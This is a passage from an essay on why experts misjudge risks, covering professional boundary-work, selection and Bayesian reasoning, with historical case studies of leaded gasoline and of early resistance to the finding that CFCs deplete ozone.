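Boundary-work can also protect a profession from blame. In 1982, US officials worried that the Soviet military was benefiting from American science, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences argued against new controls on university research. The panel said that universities produced basic knowledge and that most leaks had other sources, such as espionage and equipment sales. But when it asked for more money for science, it stressed how much technology depended on basic research. Gieryn notes that the boundary between science and its applications was clear in the first argument and blurred in the second. A profession could similarly take credit for a chemical's uses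 and blame users for the harm.

Boundary-work concerns what experts argue in public, and they can do it despite private doubts. It should be most intense when a rival profession claims authority over the question or a government threatens to regulate. It should also focus more on credentials and methods than on measurements. Motivated reasoning alone would give a chemist no particular reason to care whether a physician is allowed to speak.

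### Who joins the field and what they learn there

The surveys could not rule out *selection*, the effect of people's views on which jobs they take, and this effect can be large. Suppose 50 of 100 graduates think a technology is dangerous and the other 50 are unworried. If 40 of the unworried graduates and 10 of the worried ones go to work on it, 80% of the new experts will be unworried. If half of the worried experts later leave, the figure rises to 89%. Nobody has changed their opinion, but an outsider might conclude that the work had made these people complacent.

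The profession itself may screen out some people who worry about the technology. In *The Profession of Science and its Powers*, Ben-David lists control over admission among the features that science shares with medicine and law, and says that professions use it to maintain their standards and status. If those who control admission see this worry as a sign of poor judgement, they will admit fewer people who have it, while sincerely trying to keep standards high.

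If selection explains the gap, the gap should already exist on people's first day at work and should not widen with experience. People who leave should also be more worried than those who stay. Professional identity would then be a poor explanation for the experts' confidence, because they would have been confident before they acquired that identity.

*Training* can also lead experts to overlook a harm without meaning to. The bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck argued in 1935 that groups of researchers share habits of thought that limit which problems seem important and what kinds of answers they look for. The chemist Michael Polanyi added that scientists learn much of what they know through apprenticeship, without putting it into words.

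The differences can be mundane. *Scientific novelty beyond the experiment* describes how botanists and microbiologists classified cyanobacteria, or blue-green algae, differently. Campanario reports that a biochemical journal rejected Arne Tiselius's paper on separating proteins with an electric field, apparently because it was too "physical". The paper contributed to his Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* considers differences in expertise a valid reason for scientists to disagree, unlike being paid by a company or defending one's own theories at all costs.

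An expert whose training didn't cover a type of harm would probably miss it everywhere, even in a competitor's product or another field's technology. A chemist who never learned how lead accumulates in the body would probably be equally calm about lead in paint, gasoline and water pipes. Teaching the chemist some physiology should help, but it would do little for an expert who dismissed the risk to protect a reputation. Training can also make experts worry too much if they learn to look for harms but not to estimate how common they are.

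### How a discounted study changes a belief

Bayes' rule can show how much difference a modest bias makes. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 5% chance that a compound is harmful, which is odds of 1 to 19. A study then finds harm. A good study might be 10 times more likely to find harm if the compound is harmful than if it is safe. This number is called the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying the odds by it gives 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%.

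If the study instead comes from an outsider and the expert discounts it to a ratio of 2, the odds become only 2 to 19, or 9.5%. Both experts have moved in the right direction, but one now thinks that harm is a serious possibility and the other still thinks it unlikely.

The discount could be reasonable. Suppose a sound study would find harm half the time if the compound were harmful and 5% of the time if it were safe, which gives the ratio of 10. A botched study would find harm half the time either way. An expert who thinks the outsider had a 44% chance of botching the work should use a ratio of about 2. That estimate isn't absurd for a first attempt in an unfamiliar field, but it is a specific claim about the outsider's competence that other people can check.

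The final estimate does not reveal which experts are biased. Someone who began with a 1% probability and gave the study its full weight would end up at 9.2%, almost the same as the expert who discounted it. It helps to see how the experts respond to a second study of the same quality that finds no harm, with a likelihood ratio of one tenth:

| Expert | At the start | After the study finding harm | After the study finding no harm |
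|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both studies full weight | 5% | 34% | 5% |
| Discounts only the study finding harm | 5% | 9.5% | 1% |
| Starts more sceptical, gives both full weight | 1% | 9.2% | 1% |

Two equally good studies with opposite results should cancel out, and they do for a sceptic who treats them equally. An expert who discounts only the unwelcome one ends up more confident than before, much like the people who read about capital punishment.

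Discounting unwelcome studies usually delays a change of mind rather than preventing it. Two independent studies, each with a ratio of 10, would raise the first expert's estimate from 5% to 84%. An expert who discounts each study's ratio to 2 would need five studies to get past 50%. Only an expert who gives unwelcome studies a ratio of 1, meaning no weight, will never be persuaded.

### How two experts can agree on the risk and disagree about acting

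Experts who agree about the evidence can still disagree about what to do, because they count different costs. The *threshold for action* is the probability of harm above which a person thinks precautions are worth their cost. It depends on the cost of a false alarm, meaning precautions against a harm that doesn't exist, and the cost of a miss, meaning a real harm that nobody prevents. For simplicity, suppose that precautions against a real harm work completely and count as costing nothing. If the probability of harm is *p*, doing nothing costs *p* times the cost of a miss on average, and taking precautions costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. The two are equal when:

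threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose one expert rates the loss from a false alarm at 10 and the loss from a miss at 100. This expert will want precautions if the risk is above 10 ÷ 110, or about 9%. A second expert agrees about the miss but rates the loss from a false alarm at 2, which gives a threshold of 2 ÷ 102, or about 2%. If both think the risk is 5%, the second will want precautions and the first will not. More data on the risk would settle their disagreement only if it moved their estimate above 9% or below 2%.

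Professional identity could make experts more reluctant to risk a false alarm. If the people who developed a technology abandoned it without good reason, they would waste years of their work and embarrass their field. Whether society should count those losses is debatable, but it should certainly count the lost benefits of the technology, which its developers may understand better than anyone. Requiring strong evidence of danger before abandoning a technology is therefore not in itself a sign of bias.

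Identity could also lower the threshold. A scientist who takes pride in being careful might be more ashamed of releasing something dangerous than of raising a false alarm. If that scientist gave a miss a weight of 500 instead of 100, and a false alarm a weight of 10, the threshold would be just under 2%.

### Motives do not refute arguments

The main objection to this line of thought is that explaining why somebody holds a belief does not show that the belief is false. Philosophers call the mistake of assuming that it does the genetic fallacy. A chemist who defends a compound out of pride may have excellent data, and the anatomists of Edinburgh were right about phrenology whatever they stood to lose. Professional identity can also influence those who warn of risks. A toxicologist's reputation may depend on a hazard being real, and colleagues who have campaigned against a product may not welcome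 evidence that it is safe.

The objection is correct about arguments. If an expert publishes measurements, other people should check the measurements, and the expert's feelings about the profession are irrelevant. But most people, including most officials, can't check them and have to rely on the expert's word. If a chemist would call the compound safe whether or not it was, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. People should then look for other evidence rather than conclude that the compound is dangerous.

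A fair analysis examines both sides in the same way. Delborne (2016), in *Suppression and dissent in science*, recommends studying how scientists resist an unorthodox claim without first assuming who is right. Researchers funded by tobacco companies were wrong to resist the early evidence against smoking, while health professionals are right to resist claims that condoms are useless against HIV. Delborne also describes Brian Martin's *double-standard test*, which asks whether a dissident is treated differently from other scientists with similar records.

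Even a clear double standard does not show that the dissident is correct. Delborne cites research that found journals and funders often held parapsychologists, who study supposed psychic powers, to stricter standards than other scientists, but this is not evidence that such powers exist. Delborne adds that it may be rational to demand more evidence for claims that would overturn accepted ideas, as the sceptic who starts at 1% does.

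In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan remarks that applying these explanations only to people one disagrees with may itself be motivated reasoning. The earlier calculation also works in reverse. Suppose that a toxicologist who made a career of warning about the compound also starts at 5%, gives the study finding harm its full ratio of 10, but discounts the reassuring study by moving its ratio from a tenth to a half. The toxicologist ends up at 21%, while the chemist who discounted the study finding harm is at 1%. Had both given the two studies their full weight, they would have stayed at 5%.

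## Why was leaded gasoline judged safe for forty years?

At the 1925 conference, Robert Kehoe said he did not regard his data on leaded gasoline as "conclusive in any way". In 1966 he told a Senate subcommittee that there was "not the slightest evidence" that motorists and traffic policemen were breathing in more lead than in 1937. American officials mostly relied on him in the four decades between. The lead industry paid his salary, which is the obvious explanation for his confidence, but not for why people the industry didn't pay believed him.

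### The deaths at the plants

Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923, before anyone had tested what its exhaust would do to the public. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, traced the early warnings through government archives. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". The Surgeon General wrote to du Pont to ask about the danger. Thomas Midgley, whose team at General Motors had discovered the lead additive, replied that the question had received serious thought but there were no experimental data. He still expected the average street to have too little lead to detect.

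The concentrated additive, tetraethyl lead, soon killed some of the men who made it. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, counts seven deaths at factories in Ohio and southern New Jersey between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924. Nobody outside the companies saw the connection. In the last week of October 1924, five men died at a Standard Oil plant at Bayway, New Jersey. Thirty-five of the other 44 workers there had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms.

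Midgley blamed the workers for ignoring instructions. He washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters and said he was taking no chance whatever. A year earlier he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. He probably believed some of what he said, since his employer's profits gave him a reason to defend the product but hardly one to risk his own health.

General Motors was paying the US Bureau of Mines to study exhaust from leaded gasoline, and by late 1924 the contract gave the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation a veto over publication. The Bureau released its findings the day after the fifth Bayway death and called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton and others objected that the Bureau had kept the test animals in well-ventilated cages where lead dust could not accumulate. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey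 banned sales of leaded gasoline, and on 5 May 1925, two weeks before the Surgeon General's conference, Ethyl suspended sales everywhere.

### What the physicians said in 1925

Kehoe was 31 at the time of the conference, and other physicians there did not defer to him. They objected mainly to his controls, the unexposed men he compared with garage workers. He had recruited these men through an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, where he believed nobody had ever sold leaded gasoline, asked about their past jobs, and sent their samples to the laboratory without their histories. He had results for only 10 of the 64 controls, and he said the lead in them surprised him as much as anyone in the room.

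David Edsall, a Harvard dean with long experience of lead poisoning, said they would have to disregard the work, because finding so much lead in unexposed men meant something had gone wrong. Edsall thought the companies could make the manufacture of tetraethyl lead reasonably safe, but he was more worried about garages and exhaust. A factory can control its workers, but he expected garage workers and drivers to ignore warnings, as house painters did. Governments were already starting to remove lead from paint because instructing painters had failed.

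Hamilton asked the chemists to find a substitute. She said British chemists had replaced a poisonous varnish for warplanes during the war after only 12 deaths. The companies answered that no substitute existed. Kovarik found that General Motors and Standard Oil had discussed alternatives, including alcohol and benzene, before and after the conference, and that Midgley had called alcohol "the fuel of the future" in a 1922 internal memo. In 1923 Midgley estimated that leaded gasoline could bring in about $36 million a year. The alternatives may have been more expensive or less convenient, since a penny's worth of lead treated a gallon. But the companies publicly denied that there were alternatives while discussing them privately. That looks like protecting a product, and neither professional pride nor motivated reasoning explains it well.

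Some health officials with no evident tie to the companies were also unconvinced of the danger. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, ran Detroit's health department, which had interviewed 170 men who handled the fluid or the gasoline. Of these, 137 had spilled it on themselves or had been squirted with it, and 16 of the 137 had felt slight effects such as burning or blotches. Vaughan thought the figures so far gave no grounds for a ban, but he left it to physiologists to say whether lead would do harm later.

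### What 252 men could show

The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint a committee of experts and insisted that only public money pay for its work. The seven members included Edsall, Reid Hunt of Harvard and C.-E. A. Winslow of Yale. They reported in January 1926, after a study of 252 men:

| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using unleaded gasoline | 36 |
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 |
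| Garage and filling-station workers, unleaded gasoline | 21 |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded gasoline | 57 |
| Workers in two plants with heavy lead dust | 61 |

Some of the men had stippled red blood cells, a possible effect of lead, but the committee saw no obvious outward signs of poisoning. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting the fuel, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use.

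A study like this can detect fairly quick poisoning in working men. It was poorly suited to detecting slow harm because the drivers had used leaded gasoline for only two years, and it included no children. To estimate the lead in street air, the committee relied on a company test, which found that 70% of the lead in gasoline stayed in the engine and half of the rest ended up in the oil. From this, Hunt made a "very tentative" estimate of 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. City air in the 1960s contained more than 1 microgram per cubic metre. Growth in traffic explains part of the fiftyfold difference, but Kovarik points out that an engine stores lead only at first.

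The committee members knew most of this. They wrote that they had studied few people for a short time, that widespread use might create new conditions, and that even slight storage of lead might eventually cause chronic disease. They said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress to fund it.

Edsall had told the conference that the evidence "perfectly clearly" showed a hazard, yet he signed the report. He may not have changed his mind about the danger, since he had said in May that only long and careful study could show how serious it was. The committee had seven months to decide whether there were grounds for a ban, which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted one. The Surgeon General had also told the conference that no federal law would let him stop interstate sales even if the fuel proved harmful.

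Congress never paid for the follow-up research. Kehoe argued that the industry should pay for further studies under Public Health Service supervision, and it did. Sales resumed in June 1926. Many people wrongly took the report as a finding that leaded gasoline was safe.

### Kehoe's rule and Kehoe's laboratory

Kehoe had told the conference that the company would stop distributing leaded gasoline "from that moment" if anyone showed that it was an actual danger to the public, but that it was too useful to discard on the basis of opinions. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that this offer set the terms of the debate for the next four decades.

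Kehoe's demand for proof of harm, though it sounds scientifically sensible, allowed a slow poison to stay on sale until somebody proved it was harmful. Such harm may take decades to appear and may look like other illnesses. The manufacturers paid for nearly all the studies that could have detected it, and because every study has weaknesses, a company could always ask for another. Kehoe also didn't say what would count as proof, and no law bound the company to keep his promise to stop sales if harm was shown.

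The industry had a fair reply. Nriagu quotes a complaint from a 1975 editorial that people who wanted proof of safety didn't define proof either, and that nobody can be certain any substance is absolutely safe. Requiring such certainty would keep many harmless products off the market. But the 1926 committee had asked for a middle course, in which sales would be allowed while independent scientists watched for harm.

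Instead, Kehoe did most of the monitoring. General Motors had hired him in 1924 to investigate hazards at the plants. The lead industry later built him a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research and paid all but one dollar a year of his salary, with the university paying the dollar. He directed the laboratory while also serving as a professor of industrial medicine and Ethyl's medical director. He also became president of the American Industrial Hygiene Association and the American Academy of Occupational Medicine. He told the university's president that his laboratory was "the only source of new information" on health standards for lead.

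Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, describes this as an almost complete monopoly on data. Needleman is not a neutral source, because the lead industry's experts later attacked his own research, but Kehoe's boast supports him on this point.

### How lead came to seem normal

Kehoe's case for safety began in 1925, when he was surprised to find lead in people who had never handled leaded gasoline. He kept finding it in such people and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. He then had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead, in some cases for years, and found that their bodies came to excrete about as much as they took in. He saw no poisoning below a certain level of lead in the blood. Since most Americans were well below that level, he concluded that they were safe.

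Kehoe's critics in 1925 were too quick to dismiss his first finding, that ordinary Americans carried a good deal of lead. Joseph Aub had said that normal people had no lead in their excreta, but later work confirmed Kehoe's finding, which must have helped his reputation. His error was to assume that lead so common in people must be natural and therefore harmless.

Kehoe's control groups could not have revealed the error because they were exposed to lead too. In Dayton he used workers who did not handle tetraethyl lead but worked in the same plant as people who did. When critics objected, he went to a village outside Mexico City and found lead in the people there too, but they cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead. Kehoe measured the lead in their dishes and, according to Needleman, dismissed it. The chemicals, instruments and air in his laboratory also added lead to the samples.

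Using controls who have absorbed lead themselves raises the baseline and also hides any slight harm from ordinary amounts of lead, because both groups suffer it. Even an honest researcher would have had trouble finding unexposed controls. Hanson and Bridbord point out that before the phase-out practically every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, so researchers could not have identified effects below that level.

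Kehoe also treated lead poisoning as a condition that a person either had or did not have. Physicians diagnosed it from signs such as colic, paralysis or convulsions, so a child who had become a little slower at school did not count as poisoned. Edsall had warned in 1925 that vague ill health was much more common among lead workers than these signs.

Kehoe may not have originated the idea of a balance. Frank Howard of Standard Oil recalled in 1960 that Midgley had pointed out "from the outset" that everybody was exposed to lead and that what mattered was intake and output. Howard said this had seemed to settle the problem and answer "the hysteria". If he remembered correctly, the company had reached its conclusion before its physician had much evidence for it.

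### A geochemist with a cleaner laboratory

Clair Patterson (not the Francis Patterson of the 1925 conference) began studying lead to find the age of the Earth. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the proportions of the two in a meteorite show how old it is. Using this method, Patterson put the Earth's age at 4.55 billion years. He had to measure very small amounts of lead, and stray lead from the air, the water and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples. He therefore built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals, where people wore gowns and masks. Toxicologists looking for the much larger amounts that cause colic did not need these precautions.

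Patterson then looked for the source of the stray lead. According to Caltech, his university, he and his colleagues found high levels of lead at the surface of the Pacific and much lower levels further down, which suggested that the lead was recent and came from above. In the winter of 1962–63 they collected snow on Mount Lassen in northern California. The lead in it had the same mixture of isotopes, or atomic varieties, as air from Los Angeles and gasoline from San Diego, but a different mixture from lead in prehistoric sediments off the coast.

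In 1965 Clair Patterson published "Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man". He estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors, and that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount. He also wrote that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult", a claim that went further than his measurements. He had shown that the lead in people's bodies was unnatural, but he had not examined any patients, and he inferred the harm from the size of the increase.

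The journal's editor asked Kehoe to review the paper. Kehoe wrote that Patterson was "woefully ignorant" of the field he had entered and called his ideas about natural lead in the body "remarkably naive". He still recommended publication, so that readers could see the paper's faults and others could answer it. He praised Patterson for showing how much people had altered the face of the Earth, but he thought the human body had proved flexible enough to cope with the extra lead.

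Other toxicologists were angrier, and some attacked the editor for printing the paper. Herbert Stokinger, a former head of toxicology at the Public Health Service and a friend of Kehoe's, regretted its publication but admitted that it had prompted a large and necessary programme of research. Needleman attributes the anger to Patterson's "stepping outside of his field and talking about humans instead of rocks". Their reaction was boundary-work, but the toxicologists also had a legitimate complaint, because Patterson was making medical claims without medical evidence.

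Patterson later told Needleman that people from Ethyl had visited him and offered him research money to buy him out. He responded with a lecture predicting that scientists would one day show that Ethyl was poisoning people. Afterwards he lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and some of Caltech's trustees tried to have him fired.

### The Senate hearings of 1966

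Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee on air and water pollution heard both men in June 1966. Official opinion had already begun to change. Before Kehoe spoke, Surgeon General William Stewart testified that lower levels of lead might do subtle harm, especially to children and pregnant women.

Kehoe disagreed, saying that no other air pollution problem had received such intensive study with such definitive results. When Muskie asked whether doctors agreed that lead did no harm below the level that caused poisoning, Kehoe replied that not many people would be as certain as he was. Muskie asked whether he was certain, and Kehoe answered that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive".

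He also said that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the Second World War, despite the growth in traffic, because the city no longer had to burn whatever coal it could get, as it had during the war. Needleman objects that a larger share of the early samples came from industrial sites, which alone may explain the fall. Patterson, who testified a week later, presented figures from a national sampling network showing that lead in the city's air had increased.

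Patterson and Kehoe interpreted the same blood lead levels differently. Patterson told the senators that people in American cities had about 0.17 parts per million of lead in their blood (17 micrograms per 100 grams), compared with 0.11 outside cities. Kehoe put the onset of poisoning in young children at no lower than 80 micrograms per 100 grams, nearly five times the city level. Patterson compared modern people with their ancestors and classed lead levels as natural, typical or contaminated. Asked whether this was logical, he replied, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead." He saw no safe margin, because he also thought that harm increased gradually with the dose.

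### How regulators stopped waiting for proof

The next official review gave Patterson's side little support. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to assess airborne lead. The council made Kehoe a consultant but left Patterson and other scientists known for their concern about lead off the panel. A staff member explained that two of the excluded scientists might have been disruptive. A du Pont scientist who had long argued that tetraethyl lead was harmless wrote the section on adult epidemiology. The report, published in 1972, found no conclusive evidence of harm at low levels. The industry publicized it widely, but the EPA decided not to rely on it.

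The EPA did not rely on Patterson's work either. Hanson and Bridbord, who drafted the agency's rule, thought he was probably right but could not translate his findings into a limit on lead in gasoline. They also expected the industry to attack his studies in court. Their first proposal, in February 1972, used an equation that predicted the lead in people's blood from the lead in the air. After criticism from independent scientists and the industry, Hanson and Bridbord put more weight on lead that settled in dust and dirt, which children swallow. The agency issued its rule in December 1973.

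Ethyl sued, and in early 1975 a panel of judges set the rule aside. The full appeals court restored it in March 1976, holding that the Clean Air Act was precautionary and allowed the agency to act without proof of actual harm. The judges could therefore uphold the rule while the science was still unsettled. The decision reversed the burden of proof that Kehoe had proposed half a century earlier.

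Lead also ruins the platinum in catalytic converters, which car makers were about to fit to reduce other pollutants. New cars from the 1975 models onwards therefore needed unleaded gasoline regardless of concerns about children's health, but the health rule sped up the removal of lead from fuel for older cars.

The average gallon of American gasoline contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973. The legal limit fell to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986, and the United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles in 1996. The average blood lead level in children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Less lead in food and paint contributed to this decline, but between 1976 and 1980 blood lead fell in step with the use of leaded gasoline, and studies on six continents found the same close relationship.

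In 1974, Ethyl's scientists argued that nearly all the lead in the soil around houses came from paint. In *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Mielke (2018) recalls testing this claim, first by mapping garden soils in Baltimore and then by comparing soil with children's blood in Minnesota. After accounting for the age of the houses, traffic and city size, the Minnesota studies linked children's blood lead to lead in the soil and identified vehicle exhaust as a major source.

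### Needleman's teeth

Patterson had inferred harm at ordinary levels of lead, and Needleman set out to measure it. A blood test can miss lead that a child absorbed years earlier, but teeth store it. Needleman and his colleagues collected baby teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren, measured the lead in them, and tested the children's intelligence, speech and language. None of the children appeared to have lead poisoning, so Kehoe's yes-or-no definition would have counted them all as healthy. In 1979 the researchers reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on the tests, even after allowing for differences such as family income and education.

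A study of this kind can't completely rule out other causes, since families with more lead in their homes may differ in ways nobody has measured. Critics raised this sort of objection in print and before the EPA, which reviewed the study and upheld its findings. In 1991 two psychologists who had testified for the tetraethyl lead industry accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. Their lawyer's firm had links to Ethyl. Needleman demanded an open hearing, 400 scientists supported him, and in 1992 a University of Pittsburgh committee unanimously found no evidence of misconduct. Liza Gross tells the story in a box in Needleman's *The Case of Deborah Rice* (2008).

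The study came too late to explain the decision to regulate, but it helped change how much lead doctors considered too much. The blood lead level that caused concern in children fell from 40 micrograms per decilitre in the early 1970s to 10 in the 1990s.

### Pride, pay and deference

Money explains the 1925 disagreement better than professional identity does. Henderson had contrasted chemists and engineers with health experts, but Kehoe was a physician, as were Edsall, Aub and Hamilton. All four heard the same evidence, and Kehoe, who worked for the manufacturer, was the most optimistic. His employment seems to have influenced his view, although Vaughan's doubts show that a health official could reach a similar view without being paid by the manufacturer.

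Pay also explains much of what happened in the following decades, including who did the research and why Kehoe's laboratory did not spend its money looking for a substitute. It explains less well why he became so much more certain, since the industry was already paying him in 1925, when he called his data inconclusive. By 1966 he had a laboratory, had held several presidencies, and had a theory of lead that his colleagues accepted. If he had admitted that his control subjects had high levels of lead, he would also have had to admit that he had misinterpreted his life's work.

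He had also produced forty years of data that seemed to support him, and a scientist who can't detect the contamination in his samples will sincerely grow more confident with each one. His uneven standards are better evidence of bias. He thought Patterson reckless for drawing large conclusions about the human body from measurements of lead in the environment. Yet he had concluded that lead was natural to humans after studying a Mexican village, even though he had found lead in the villagers' dishes.

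Kehoe's advice to publish Patterson's paper is hard to explain by pay alone, since a man who cared only about his sponsors' sales would have tried to stop it. Pride is a more natural explanation, because Kehoe seems to have been so sure of his own authority that he expected the paper to embarrass Patterson. He may also have believed in open debate.

Few public officials had helped develop leaded gasoline, so pride in it cannot explain why they deferred to him. According to Hanson and Bridbord, the vast majority of relevant published studies favoured the industry until the early 1970s, and a conscientious official who read them would have been reassured. Medical training was also reassuring, because doctors knew lead poisoning from factory workers and children who ate paint, whose symptoms were severe.

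The strongest resistance inside the government in the early 1970s came from the health department. Its secretary, Elliot Richardson, wrote that there was "no firm evidence at this time" that lead from gasoline harmed the general public. Some of the resistance came from resentment that the new EPA had taken over part of the department's work. Many specialists were also trying to get lead paint out of children's homes, and feared that a campaign against gasoline would divert attention and money. They had built their careers on protecting children from lead, which made them slower to accept a second source of it.

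In 1975 the department's own toxicology committee asked for a review of the evidence, and the reviewers recommended phasing lead out of gasoline.

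## Who resisted the finding that CFCs destroy ozone, and what ended the resistance?

A few years after discovering the lead additive for gasoline, Thomas Midgley led the General Motors team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Unlike lead, CFCs seemed harmless, because people could breathe them safely and they hardly reacted with anything. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and eventually billions of spray cans. When two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, the largest producer promised to stop making them if good evidence of harm appeared, much as Robert Kehoe had promised for leaded gasoline. Fourteen years passed before the company announced that it would stop. But the producers never controlled the evidence as Kehoe had, and some of the resistance came from scientists who did not make or sell CFCs.

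### A gas too stable to disappear

In January 1972 F. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, learned at a conference that the British scientist James Lovelock had found a CFC in the air of both hemispheres. Rowland wondered what would happen to the compound. In the American Meteorological Society's *Interview of F. Sherwood Rowland* (2007), he recalls adding a page about the question to a research proposal for the Atomic Energy Commission, which had long funded his work on radioactive atoms. Mario Molina, who had just finished his doctorate, joined him in 1973 and chose the problem from several options.

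Rowland and Molina (2001), in *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle*, describe how they went through the usual ways in which a gas leaves the atmosphere. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases, rain washes out soluble ones, and others oxidize. CFCs are transparent and insoluble, and they don't react with the oxidizing agents in the air. They therefore last until they reach the middle of the stratosphere, the layer between about 15 and 50 kilometres up. There they meet energetic ultraviolet light that ozone keeps from reaching the ground, and it breaks off a chlorine atom:

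CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl

Molina and Rowland calculated that this would take about 50 years on average for CCl₃F and 100 years for CCl₂F₂, the other main CFC. They then asked what the chlorine would do. Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara (2022), in *F. Sherwood Rowland*, give the answer as a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Net result: O₃ + O → 2 O₂

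In the first reaction, the chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide gives its oxygen to a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine to destroy more ozone. Because the cycle does not use up the chlorine, a single CFC molecule can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules, according to a 2000 UC Irvine profile of Rowland. CFCs could therefore deplete ozone even though they were present in parts per trillion and ozone in parts per million. Less ozone would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

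Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had found the same chlorine cycle some months earlier, but they were thinking of chlorine from volcanoes and the space shuttle. Molina and Rowland's paper appeared in *Nature* in June 1974 and attracted little attention until September, when they presented the work to the American Chemical Society and called for an end to CFC releases. They relied on reaction rates that other chemists had measured in the laboratory, and nobody had yet detected a loss of ozone.

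### Producers, the spray-can trade and a hired critic

DuPont, which had more than half of the American capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's, began asking about their effects before Molina and Rowland did. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) quotes DuPont's 1972 invitation to other manufacturers, in which the company called it "prudent" to investigate what CFCs might do to plants and animals. Nineteen companies formed a research panel that eventually spent at least $20 million, so they were not, strictly speaking, dismissing the hazard.

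But DuPont was also campaigning against regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that DuPont urged Congress and federal agencies to wait two or three years for better science, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. In a newspaper advertisement on 30 June 1975, DuPont promised to stop making any compounds that "reputable evidence" showed to cause a health hazard by depleting ozone but, like Kehoe, did not say what evidence would qualify.

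Companies that sold spray cans were more aggressive. The magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents. But the resistance first broke down in the same industry, when Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs as propellants. Other companies followed, and sales of CFC sprays collapsed before any government had banned them nationally. The United States banned most of these sprays in 1978. Few European countries did the same, and Imperial Chemical Industries, the main British CFC producer, was slow to accept the science even after governments had agreed a treaty. This part of the account comes from Andersen and colleagues, who worked on the phase-out and have little sympathy for the companies that opposed it.

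The industry also found scientists to argue its case. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes the American tour that the industry arranged in 1975 for Richard Scorer, a British expert on air pollution. Scorer argued from a general belief that the atmosphere was too robust for human activity to do it much harm, without identifying a mistake in the chlorine cycle. He may well have been sincere, since an industry looking for a speaker will naturally choose one who already agrees with it.

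### Lovelock and the academic chemists

Lovelock had invented the detector that made it possible to find CFCs in the air. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) describes him as an independent scientist who deliberately kept away from large research institutions. He had assumed that CFCs were inert and harmless, and thought they might help trace how air moves. According to *Sherwood Rowland* (Brooks, 2012), after the warning he called for a "bit of British caution" and complained of Rowland and Molina's "missionary" zeal for a ban.

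Lovelock's original assumption comes close to dismissal, but an expert could make it without wanting to protect CFCs. Molina later learned that other groups had considered the same question and concluded that CFCs were too stable and dilute to worry about. Those groups were right about the lower atmosphere. The call for caution was a different objection, because someone could accept the chemistry and still think it too early to ban a useful product based on a calculation.

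Academic chemists had little obvious financial reason to resist, but many were cool towards Rowland. In the 2000 profile, Cicerone said that university scientists distrust colleagues who campaign in public. Even in the department Rowland had founded at Irvine, some chemists disliked the controversy, and others resented the intrusion of meteorology into chemistry. Professional identity seems most relevant to this part of the ozone story, although pride in chemistry did not prevent two chemists from giving the warning. The chemists who objected were defending an idea of how a chemist should behave and what counts as chemistry, rather than defending CFCs.

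Rowland thought that scientists' reactions depended on how close they were to the subject. Those who worked near it came to realize that a lot of science supported the hypothesis, while those further away could more easily call it ridiculous, for example because CFCs are heavier than air. The atmosphere mixes too thoroughly for their weight to matter, and aircraft measurements later showed the same concentration of the CFC CCl₃F, to within half a percent, from 2,000 to 30,000 feet. Rowland was not a neutral judge of his critics, but those who made the argument about weight probably lacked knowledge more than they felt threatened.

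### Did chemistry departments shun Rowland?

According to many accounts, chemistry departments stopped inviting Rowland to speak for about a decade, but the accounts differ on whether the invitations stopped entirely. After his death in 2012, the Environmental Defense Fund wrote that he had reportedly received "not a single invitation" from a chemistry department. Brooks writes that almost no departments invited him. According to the 2000 profile, invitations from other universities "dwindled to a trickle" for more than a decade.

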